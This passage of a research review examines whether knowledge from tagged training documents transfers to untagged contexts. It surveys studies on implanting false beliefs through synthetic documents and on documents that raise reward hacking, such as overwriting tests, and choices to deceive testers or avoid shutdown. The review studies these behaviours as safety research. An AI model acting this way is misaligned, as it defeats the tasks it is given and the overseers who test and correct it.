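Blum and colleagues argue that a model separates its languages when it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts. This is likely when the language helps to predict the answer (high informativeness) and the model can easily recognise it (high extractability). The researchers changed each property separately, so this is stronger evidence than the correlations.

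They gave people their cities at random, but chance still leaves some cities paired more often with one language than the other. One of their datasets has 1,000 births spread over 100 cities, or about ten per city. If each birth goes to one language or the other by a coin flip, about a third of cities will have a split of 7 to 3 or worse. These imbalances make the language a slightly useful hint about the city before a model can recall individual people.

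Birth years differ from cities because there are only 20 of them, with about 50 births each, so a split as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. This may explain why one of the paper's models perfectly recalled birth years, but not cities, across languages, although the paper doesn't offer this explanation.

To test the effect of these imbalances, the researchers extended a dataset in which few facts appeared in both languages. They made two versions, adding the same new facts to each. In the balanced version, they put each new fact in the language where its answer was rarer, until each answer was equally common in both. In the imbalanced version, they put it in the language where its answer was already more common. Neither version increased the number of facts stated in both languages. The imbalanced data consistently gave the worst cross-language accuracy, and balancing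 improved accuracy even when no fact appeared in both languages.

To vary extractability, or how easily a model can tell which language a text is in, the researchers changed how the models read text. By default every word was one token, so any template word identified the language. They then trained models that read one character at a time and had to combine many characters to recognise a language. With all templates in lower case, these models had the highest cross-language accuracy at every level of overlap. Accuracy dropped when one language was in lower case and the other in capitals, although the models and the content were the same. Giving each language more templates also raised accuracy substantially, perhaps because the model then has more to learn before it can sort the templates into two groups.

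The experiments used only two languages, and each test required recalling a single fact without reasoning. Models with a tenth or ten times as many parameters behaved similarly, but even the largest had only about 20 million. Blum and colleagues use the same two properties to interpret results from large models with natural languages, but those results need to be examined separately.

### What this suggests for tags

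Blum and colleagues did not study tags, so the following is inference. A dedicated tag is very easy to recognise because it is a single token that occurs nowhere else. It is also far more informative than the accidental imbalances between the artificial languages, since a tag on documents about chemical weapons makes the names of certain compounds much more likely from the first word on. The tag may add little once a prompt has named its subject, but the language hint also became redundant once the models had learned the facts, and by then they had already formed separate representations. Because a tag is both easy to recognise and informative, it favours separate representations and low transfer.

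Untagged documents that state the same facts should instead help knowledge transfer, like the facts stated in both languages. The training data will contain some of these anyway, because ordinary web pages repeat part of what the disallowed documents contain and classifiers miss some disallowed documents. A developer who wants knowledge to transfer could add more, for example by leaving a random sample of the milder disallowed documents untagged. Tagging some ordinary documents should also help, since the tag would then be less predictive of the content. A developer who wants to confine knowledge to tagged contexts would avoid both measures.

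Tagged documents differ from the artificial languages mainly in wording. Changing the language replaced every word except the name and the answer, while removing a tag leaves the sentence about the company and its founder in the same ordinary English. The model has also learned to read such sentences from the whole untagged corpus. Any difference between the two context states must come from attention to one earlier token, the tag. In the terms of the second toy model, the shared features should be strong and the tag-specific features weak, unless training makes the tag important enough to amplify the tag-specific ones.

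Blum's worst models still recalled 40% of facts across languages that shared only names and answers. It would be surprising if a tag that leaves every word in place reduced recall more than an equally informative language did. But real tags are more informative than the artificial languages, and the results don't show how much that reduces recall. An experiment could measure this by using the same templates in both contexts, placing one extra token before half of the facts, and varying how well that token predicts the answers.

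### Random strings in encyclopedia articles and children's stories

Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, used a setup closer to tagging in one respect, because the item their model had to recall looked the same in both contexts and only the text before it changed. They trained a model of 162 million parameters on roughly equal amounts of Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each source they made 32 random strings of 8 to 512 tokens, using eight tokens that occurred nowhere else. They pasted each string over ordinary text at 8,192 random places in its own source and nowhere in the other.

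The recall test used a new passage from one of the sources, followed by the first few tokens of a string, and measured the average log-probability of the remaining tokens. The model always received the correct earlier tokens, so an error on one token did not affect later predictions. It recalled strings almost perfectly after passages from their own source and poorly after passages from the other.

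How poorly the strings transfer between sources depends on whether the test scores single tokens or whole strings. After 16 passes through the data, the average log-probability per token was −0.005 for Wikipedia strings inside stories and −0.015 for story strings inside Wikipedia text. A model that had learned only which eight tokens were in use would average −2.08, so more than 99% of the per-token gain from training carried over to the other source. But a whole string is right only if every token is right. At −0.015 per token, a 100-token continuation has a probability of only 22%, compared with nearly 100% in its own source. The same model could therefore have a transfer ratio of 0.99 for tokens and 0.22 for whole strings.

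Zhou and Zhang tried to close the gap by pasting half of the strings into the other source too and keeping the rest for testing. The table shows their averages converted into the probability of a 100-token continuation. The first row comes from the run with 16 passes and the others from runs with two. The last row shows CASCADE, a different training method that used no shared strings.

| Training | Wikipedia string in a story | Story string in Wikipedia text |
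|---|---|---|
| No strings in both sources | 62% | 22% |
| Half of the strings also in the other source, 2,048 times each | 93% | 80% |
| Half of the strings also in the other source, 8,192 times each | 99% | 97% |
| CASCADE | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The tested strings never appeared in the other source during training, so results on them improved only because other strings appeared there. Overlap for some facts therefore helped the rest, as in Blum's experiments and the theorem of Huang and colleagues. But Zhou and Zhang judge that results became useful only with at least one copy in the other source for every four in the original, and they consider this much rewriting prohibitive in practice.

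Random strings are a hard case for transfer for several reasons. A string has no name or subject that could help the model retrieve it. With 64 strings built from eight tokens, the opening that distinguishes a string is probably only four or five tokens long, while the passage before it can run to hundreds. That passage is easy to recognise and rules out half of the strings. Nothing the model learns from ordinary text helps it store or retrieve a random string, whereas a statement about a company's founder uses mechanisms trained on millions of other sentences. Ordinary facts should therefore transfer past a tag more easily. Random strings have the advantage that a model can't infer them from anything else it knows.

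CASCADE trains on overlapping windows of text in eight lengths, from 8 to 1,024 tokens, and counts the loss only on the second half of each window. Every string fills a large part of some window, with little or no Wikipedia or story text around it. Recall across sources became almost perfect with this method, which suggests that it had failed before because the model tied each string to the text preceding it.

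Something similar could happen by accident with tags. Developers usually cut training text into windows of fixed length, and a long document may continue into a window that doesn't contain its tag. The model would then train on the later part as untagged text. This would help the document's knowledge transfer into untagged contexts, so a developer who wants to confine that knowledge to tagged contexts would have to repeat the tag in every window.

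Zhou and Zhang also tested GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, on real facts. They removed a sentence from each of three Wikipedia articles, had GPT-4o rewrite each article as a bedtime story, and asked it 100 times to fill in the gap in each version. Average accuracy fell from 48% with the original to 26% with the story for the first article, from 93% to 62% for the second and from 78% to 29% for the third. One article was about a video game composer who had studied chemistry, but in a sample answer to the story version, GPT-4o said the composer had studied music composition. The three examples illustrate the effect but can't establish its size. A bedtime story also encourages made-up answers, and the rewriting removed clues that the article contained.

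### What a fact is attached to

Earlier experiments suggest how a fact becomes tied to the text around it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with six details each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote a short biography of each. They trained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, then asked them about the other half.

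A model with 124 million parameters, trained on one biography per person with the sentences always in the same order, learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. It did better on birth dates, which came directly after the name, and got 33% of them right. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

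To see where the models kept the information, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model with one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that a person with this birth date, home town, university and degree works at this company. In the model with five varied biographies, the classifier could read all six details almost perfectly from the name alone, before the text had stated any of them.

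A tag is text that comes before a fact. If a tagged collection states the fact only once, or always in the same words, the model may associate it with all the preceding text, including the tag. If the collection states the fact in many ways, the subject's name becomes the most reliable cue, and an untagged question still contains that name. This is a reason to expect more transfer for facts repeated in varied wording. The support is indirect, because rewording and reordering change the other text around the name but leave the same tag in every tagged version. The model would learn to recall the fact without the tag only from untagged copies.

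In two other results from the same study, extra exposure to facts about some people again helped the model recall facts about others. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with one biography each. Writing varied biographies for some people significantly raised accuracy for people who had only one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) builds on the same biographies and likewise treats varied text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation.

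A model that can recite a tagged document but cannot answer questions about it will fail an untagged question for reasons unrelated to the tag. If it also fails the question with the tag, its failure without the tag is not evidence about transfer.

Varied wording may also not be enough if the model uses a fact for only one kind of task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested 230 facts on several tasks, with ten phrasings of the prompt for each task, and tracked when models acquired each fact during training. Facts that a model had acquired on one task often failed to transfer to another, again without any tag present.

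### When the form of a sentence becomes part of the question

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a subtler kind of marker in much larger models. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence form, defined by the order of its parts of speech. Statements about countries, for example, linked two things with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then tested the models on facts written in the form used for a different kind of fact.

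| Model size | Usual form | Another kind's form | Paraphrase of usual form | Paraphrase of another kind's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the form changed, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. What the sentences meant also had little effect on the models' answers. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites but kept the usual form, the models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time.

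The experiment shows that a model with billions of parameters can learn an inconspicuous marker from a modest amount of fine-tuning. It gives weaker evidence that markers block knowledge, for two reasons. First, the researchers deliberately wrote every form as a neutral statement of association, so that no word would reveal whether it concerned a country or a genre. This made the form itself the main clue to what the answer should be. A model given a place name in the form for genres has little reason to reply with a country, even if it has learned the country. Second, OLMo-2 had already been trained on trillions of tokens, which probably included many of these facts in other wording.

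A tag could also help determine what a vague prompt is asking for. If every tagged document about a company discusses its legal troubles and every untagged one discusses its products, removing the tag from a vague prompt about the company would change the answer without making any fact inaccessible. A test of transfer should therefore use questions that are clear without the tag, such as "Who founded the company?"

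### A token that marks useful documents

The closest counterpart to a tag comes from a study of how much knowledge models can store. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of information each retained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

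At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. A tagged collection of a million facts at ten bits each would take up less than 0.1% of that. The model would easily have room for a second copy of every fact, which weakens the argument that limited storage forces it to share facts between contexts. The pressure to share would be greater if the rest of the web filled the model to capacity, but even then sharing would save little space on a small collection.

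In another experiment, the researchers mixed useful biographies with junk. The junk made up seven eighths of the training text and described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than a model trained without junk. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the gap shrank to a factor of two. The model was not told what the token meant and had to learn during training that the text after it was worth storing. With the token and 300 exposures, the model stored as much useful knowledge as the junk-free model had after 100.

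The large factor mostly reflects slow learning, not a permanent loss of capacity. Without any token, the capacity loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.3 when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm even at 100 exposures.

The model trained without junk is a filtered model, so the experiment compares filtering with tagging. For the same number of exposures, tagging recovered most but not all of the benefit of filtering on the useful facts. The researchers add in a footnote that putting a token on the junk works as well as putting one on the useful text, which is the same arrangement as a disallowed tag.

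Neither arrangement tests cross-tag transfer. When the token marked the useful biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li reported no results for the same facts without it. When it marked the junk, the useful facts were untagged in both training and testing, so no transfer between tagged and untagged contexts was needed. The junk also contained almost nothing that could have transferred. In a run with 200,000 useful people, each junk person appeared only 0.2 times on average.

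The experiment shows that a tag can change how much a model learns from each part of its training text. A model may learn less from tagged documents if most of what they contain is too rare to remember, and more if they are unusually rich in facts it can learn. This would change the tagged score whether or not knowledge transfers, which is another reason to compare a tagged model with one trained on the same documents without tags. Researchers could test transfer without further training by using the models that saw a token on every useful biography. They would start a biography without its token and check whether the model still completes it correctly.

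## Facts stated in one document and used in another

An untagged question rarely has the same form as the document that contains its answer. A tagged report might explain how a safety test works, while the untagged prompt puts a model in such a test and asks what it will do next. To use the report there, the model needs out-of-context learning, which Huang and colleagues' theorem describes for a very small transformer. The experiments below use full-sized language models and more natural facts. Most don't use tags, but in a few, the training documents begin with a marker that is absent from the test.

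### A chatbot known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, both early models, on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. The training text described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German whatever the language of the question, but included no examples of its replies. The researchers then asked the model an English question in a prompt that cast it as Pangolin, and checked whether it answered in German. In a harder version, one document named the company that made Pangolin, another described how Pangolin replies, and the prompt mentioned only the company.

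The models could do this only if the training text paraphrased each description many times, and larger models did it better. Allen-Zhu and Li found that plain recall also required varied wording.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left out even the description and fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one city that appeared only under a code. No single document was enough to identify the city, yet the model could afterwards name it as Paris and answer questions that depended on knowing this. Results were unreliable for smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts. A model trained on filtered data might likewise infer a removed fact from clues in the remaining text, which is one more reason to subtract its score when measuring transfer.

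Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, ran the Pangolin test in reverse. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for some evidence. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then filled a conversation with replies typical of one chatbot and asked the model for its name. After German replies, GPT-4o named Pangolin more often than before. It did poorly on the other two, and after vowel-heavy replies it was less likely to name Axolotl than with no examples. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three.

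In their second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl picked up this pattern more strongly than one that wasn't. What a model learns from descriptions can therefore affect how it responds to later training, even when an ordinary test doesn't reveal it.

### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable statements

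In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used the design closest to tagging. They asked whether a model learns more from sources that have proved useful for predicting its other training text. A Wikipedia article, for example, is probably more useful for this than a post on the message board 4chan.

In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. A definition linked an alias to a person and began with a tag, a random string of six characters. For example, a definition with the tag "qwerty" might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The questions used only the alias, and the correct answer to what xyz did would be "queen". There were six questions per person, on gender, birth,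 death, region, occupation and nationality.

Definitions and questions were separate training examples, and no question had a tag. Whenever the model used a definition to answer a question, it was using information from a tagged context in an untagged one.

The first training stage taught the model which tag marked reliable definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted them. For example, if an unreliable definition identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else. For each alias, the model trained on five of the six questions and was tested on the sixth. Another group of aliases had questions but no definitions.

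The model did better on the test questions with a reliable definition than with none, and slightly worse with an unreliable one. So it had also absorbed some of the unreliable definitions, even though using them could only hurt its predictions on the training questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this probably happened because the model simply associated each alias with the name beside it.

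In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions. This time all the definitions were true, so only the tag distinguished them. The model still answered questions better about aliases defined under the reliable tag. Its training loss was essentially the same under both tags, so it had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

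The gap was wider when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias. On these questions, definitions under a brand-new tag also worked better than those under the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this, and the reliable tag worked better when they merged the two stages into one.

The reported differences between tags are small but significant. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared, weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on training on web text.

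The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted reliability, and the model relied on the tags more when they were more informative. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied more on the definitions that agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag.

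The model learned to discount definitions under the unreliable tag because untagged questions kept contradicting them. Disallowed documents about chemical weapons or the monitoring of AI systems, however, are mostly true, and untagged text on related subjects will tend to agree with them. The model should therefore learn to treat the disallowed tag as a mark of useful text and absorb more from the documents that carry it. It is more likely to discount tagged fiction or falsehoods, which the rest of the corpus often contradicts. This is an inference, and the experiment can't provide a transfer ratio because none of its questions included the tag.

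### How a tag changes the effect of an update

The one-step formula suggests that a model could learn differently from the same kind of sentence under two different tags, because the tag may change how well a definition's gradient aligns with a question's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment directly for the second-stage definitions and their questions during the first stage, before the model had trained on either.

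The gradients were averaged over the tokens of each example, joined across all parameters into one vector, and compared by cosine similarity. Gradients for definitions under the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for their questions than gradients for definitions under the unreliable tag were. The plain inner product, the quantity in the one-step formula, showed the same difference. The first stage had therefore changed the model so that a step on a reliable-looking definition would help more with untagged questions than a step on an unreliable-looking one.

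A third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed either no difference or a slight difference in the opposite direction. The researchers attributed this to the larger gradients of the reliable definitions. Larger gradients also raise the inner product, so the tag seems to affect both the size and the direction of an update.

It is less clear why training produces this alignment. Training on small random batches has a known bias towards parameter values where the gradients of different examples agree, and this bias weakens as batches grow. The difference between the tags also shrank with larger batches and disappeared when each step used nearly the whole dataset. But performance on everything else fell too, so the test doesn't establish that the bias is the cause.

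### Whether a fact keeps a record of its source

A model might store each fact with its source and check the source before using the fact. If so, it could learn to withhold every fact that appeared under a disallowed tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such a record with a linear probe, a simple classifier like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. They trained it to predict, from the model's hidden states on questions about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had carried.

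The probe failed when definitions used the usual order of tag, alias and name, and could not even detect whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second.

The order of the alias and the tag may matter because next-token prediction trains a model only to predict later text from earlier text. If the tag follows the alias, the model learns to produce the tag when it sees the alias, and it retains that association when a question mentions the alias. If the tag comes first, training doesn't require the model to recover the tag from the alias.

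Developers usually put a tag at the start of a document, before any names. On this evidence, a model that learns a fact from such a document may have no easily readable record that the fact was tagged, and so would be unable to withhold it for that reason. A tag in the middle of a document is more likely to leave a record, because the subject's name may come before it. Some training recipes remove the loss on the tag, which should weaken the link between the name and the tag. These are inferences from one experiment with very short definitions, and a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

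If the model doesn't look up the tag when it answers, the two tags probably come to have different effects when it stores the definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it plausible that the model stores reliable and unreliable definitions in different places and learns to read only from the place with the reliable ones. This doesn't explain why the probe couldn't detect a failed search.

### Documents labelled as false

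A random string means nothing until training gives it a meaning. A label in plain English should be a stronger test, because it gives a capable model a reason to discount the document at once. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such a label in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to make models believe false facts. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and other texts that take the false fact for granted, and another model trains on them.

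The main experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news events to blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A model counted as believing a fact if its answers fitted the false version better than the true one.

In the labelling test, the researchers opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both notices reduced belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims, even though the models easily recognised such documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

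A smaller experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first training stage. The model linked aliases to names better after "is" than after "is not", but it did no better on questions about the person, such as where they lived.

Subtler signs of credibility also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model's belief in the claims stayed the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests. A model can learn to trust one marker more than another, as the random strings show, but its existing idea of a good source seems to have little effect on what it learns from new text.

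One treatment did block belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with an instruction setting out the false story, calling it false and telling the model to pretend it was true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model did not believe the story. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the updates went to the part of the model that handles role-play. The instruction also supplied the facts, so the model had less need to store them. Supplying the facts can't be the whole explanation, since the longer notice also summarised the false story and the model still came to believe it. An instruction to pretend worked less well at the top of ordinary documents than in conversations.

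A developer who wants to confine knowledge to tagged contexts might therefore have more success with a tag that changes the model's role than with one that only describes the text. However, a model that is blocked from adopting a belief may still contain the information, just as a model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer.

### A neutral tag on every document

Each document in Slocum's main experiments also began with a real tag, the string "<DOCTAG>", which the researchers left out of the loss. The ordinary web pages and the conversations used to test the model had no tag. This setup is conditional training with a tag that marks exactly the documents about one fact.

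The models still treated the fact as true without the tag, but they brought it up less often. Training on synthetic documents tends to make a model bring up their subject unprompted. For example, a model trained on documents about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asks generally how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. Mixing in web pages reduced such mentions, and adding the tag reduced them further without making the models much less likely to treat the fact as true.

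This is some of the best evidence that one tag can keep a propensity out of untagged conversations while letting a fact transfer to them. It also conflicts with the first toy model, in which a tag absorbs whatever its documents have in common, because all 40,000 documents contained the false fact and it still appeared in untagged conversations. This may be because the fact matters only at certain points in a text. For example, the model needs a false claim that cakes bake at 450°F where a sentence is about to give an oven temperature, and there the nearby words are as good a cue as the tag. A tendency to talk about cakes affects the whole document, so the tag can absorb it more easily.

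The tag also made it harder for models to identify what they had learned. The researchers told models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it might be. Models trained without the tag could sometimes identify the implanted fact, but those trained with the tag and the web pages almost never could. Models mentioned the fact about as often when the researchers described the information as true, so even the successful answers seem to reflect how prominent the subject had become, not a memory of an unreliable source.

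A model gains little from storing a fact that the document's tag already states. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about roughly a thousand false facts. Each document began with a tag stating its fact. The researchers wanted a model that would believe whatever the tag stated and otherwise behave normally.

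Training on the documents alone didn't confine the effect to tagged contexts. Without the tag, the model accepted false facts at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step) and 0.77 at the highest. These rates are hard to interpret as transfer. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact scored only 0.10 on the same measure, although the training had firmly instilled that fact. The questions therefore probably concerned facts those models weren't trained on, and part of the untagged effect may be a general tendency to accept false claims.

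The remedy was to add ordinary untagged requests with answers from the original model. Sutradhar and Roger also compared the three learning rates over a short run. All three produced the same belief with the tag, but only the lowest left belief without the tag unchanged. Models trained on the same data can therefore match in tagged contexts but differ in untagged ones because of their learning rates.

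### Facts that come up without being asked for

Models can bring up newly learned material where it isn't relevant, as Slocum's did. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, each with an unusual keyword, and the models then used those keywords in unrelated contexts. The less probable a keyword was before training, the more it spread. Changing the texts or the training updates reduced the spread by 50 to 95%, and the models still learned the new information.

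Models can also use real misinformation from their training documents in other contexts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. When the models were asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of their 36 answers included claims of arson arrests. The count was 3 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and these prompts produced 13 of the 15 answers with such claims.

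The models often repeated the story of the arrests without the exact number, so a test for one specific detail from a tagged document could miss a lot of the transfer.

### Descriptions that change behaviour

In the Pangolin experiment, a model learned a harmless habit from a description. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether descriptions could also produce bad conduct. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They wrote one set of documents about a world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often does this, and another about a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

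The researchers then gave models tasks that tempted them to cheat. The largest model in one series had cheated 4.7% of the time before this training. Its rate rose to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. The rate for Claude Haiku, a separate model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One exception was the second-largest model in the series, which cheated no more often after training on documents saying that Claude often cheats.

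Further training also weakened the effect. Realistic post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that check a program. Smaller differences in flattery and milder cheating sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and used far more text on one subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

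Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the same idea from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text contained about AI. Each test question put the model in the position of an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving testers or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, they generated synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

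The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect even on questions they didn't match, while those about misaligned AIs had a modest effect that didn't extend to new questions. Both sets described which action an AI took and why, so they taught what AIs do and perhaps how to recognise the acceptable option.

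Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the documents about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text.

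Tice and colleagues used no tags, but their filtered model provides a baseline for tagging. If developers tagged the documents about AI instead of removing them, and the tag fully prevented those documents from increasing the model's propensity for misaligned actions in untagged contexts, the model should choose the misaligned action about 31% of the time on the first group of questions when prompted without the tag. A score near 45% would mean that the tag had not reduced this propensity.

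These results make it harder to hope that a model can keep the knowledge and lose the disposition. The statement that AIs deceive their testers is a fact about the world, but a model playing the part of an AI can also use it as a guide to its own behaviour. A tag that lets the fact through may therefore let the behaviour through too. Slocum's neutral tag gives some reason for optimism, because it reduced a habit while preserving a belief. But that habit was only mentioning a subject, and nobody in these studies tagged documents about how AIs behave. Some of the changes may also come from one constant shift in the model's internal states, a possibility the next section examines.

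### Where out-of-context use fails

A model can learn a fact thoroughly and still fail to use it when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. The same thing happened in the experiment with random tags. When definitions put the alias after the person's name, models did very badly at naming the person behind the alias, whichever tag the definition carried. So if a tagged document says that a company makes a compound, and a model wrongly answers an untagged question about who makes the compound, the cause might be the word order rather than the tag.

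Variety among documents matters more as questions become less direct. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied their diversity, from paraphrases of a single description to a wide range of texts. Greater diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the models' ability to use the fact to work out its consequences or make rough numerical estimates. A tagged collection that repeats its facts in one style may therefore transfer little beyond the answers to simple questions.

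Tian and Rizoiu compared how well models state a fact with how well they use it. They trained eight models on simple false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the true versions. Given a direct choice between the true and false answers, the models trained on false statements preferred the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time.

The same models then answered questions in a guessing game. A fixed program had to find a country's capital among eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained models. To answer each question, a model had to recall the capital and check it against a list without writing out any intermediate steps.

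The size of this drop depends partly on the game. The program's questions are redundant enough to correct one wrong answer, so a moderate change in the model's answers often doesn't change the final choice. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for its truthful counterparts. The false statements also competed with capitals the models had already learned well. A new fact from a tagged document would often have no such competition. The varied documents in Slocum's study produced beliefs that models used when writing code and making estimates.

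Tian and Rizoiu also found effects that direct questions miss. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. Training on the false statements had reduced the model's margin in favour of the true answer from 18.4 to 0.15 units of log-probability per token. A researcher who recorded only right and wrong answers would have concluded that nothing had transferred, so a test of cross-tag transfer should also compare the answers' probabilities.

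## Interventions inside the network: where facts are shared and what blocks their recall

When a model fails an untagged question about a fact from a tagged document, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. Researchers can't tell which from the wrong answer alone, but they can change something inside the network while it runs and see how that affects the answer. The most informative experiments of this kind use sentence forms, trigger phrases and languages instead of tags.

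### What ablation, patching and similarity can establish

Ablation disables part of the network, for example by zeroing the output of some neurons, the individual units of the small network that follows attention in each layer. If the right answer becomes less likely, the model was relying on that part. But that part may not store the fact, because recall also depends on neurons that do more general work. If the answer doesn't change, another part may have compensated.

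Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The model processes an intact prompt, then a corrupted one that no longer produces the right output. The researchers repeat the corrupted run with a single state copied from the intact run, and calculate

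recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score).

Recovery has the same form as the transfer ratio. A recovery near 1 (100%) means that the copied state is enough to restore the output in that prompt. The result depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. In one early layer, Kulumba and colleagues measured a recovery of 1% after replacing words with random noise and 47% after replacing them with common English words. Recovery was lower with noise because it also disrupted the layers that had to use the restored state. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) notes that the choice of score can also change the conclusion.

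Similarity measures, such as the unification score, compare a model's internal states without changing them. They show whether the model represents two inputs similarly, but not whether it uses what the representations have in common.

### How a model recalls a fact

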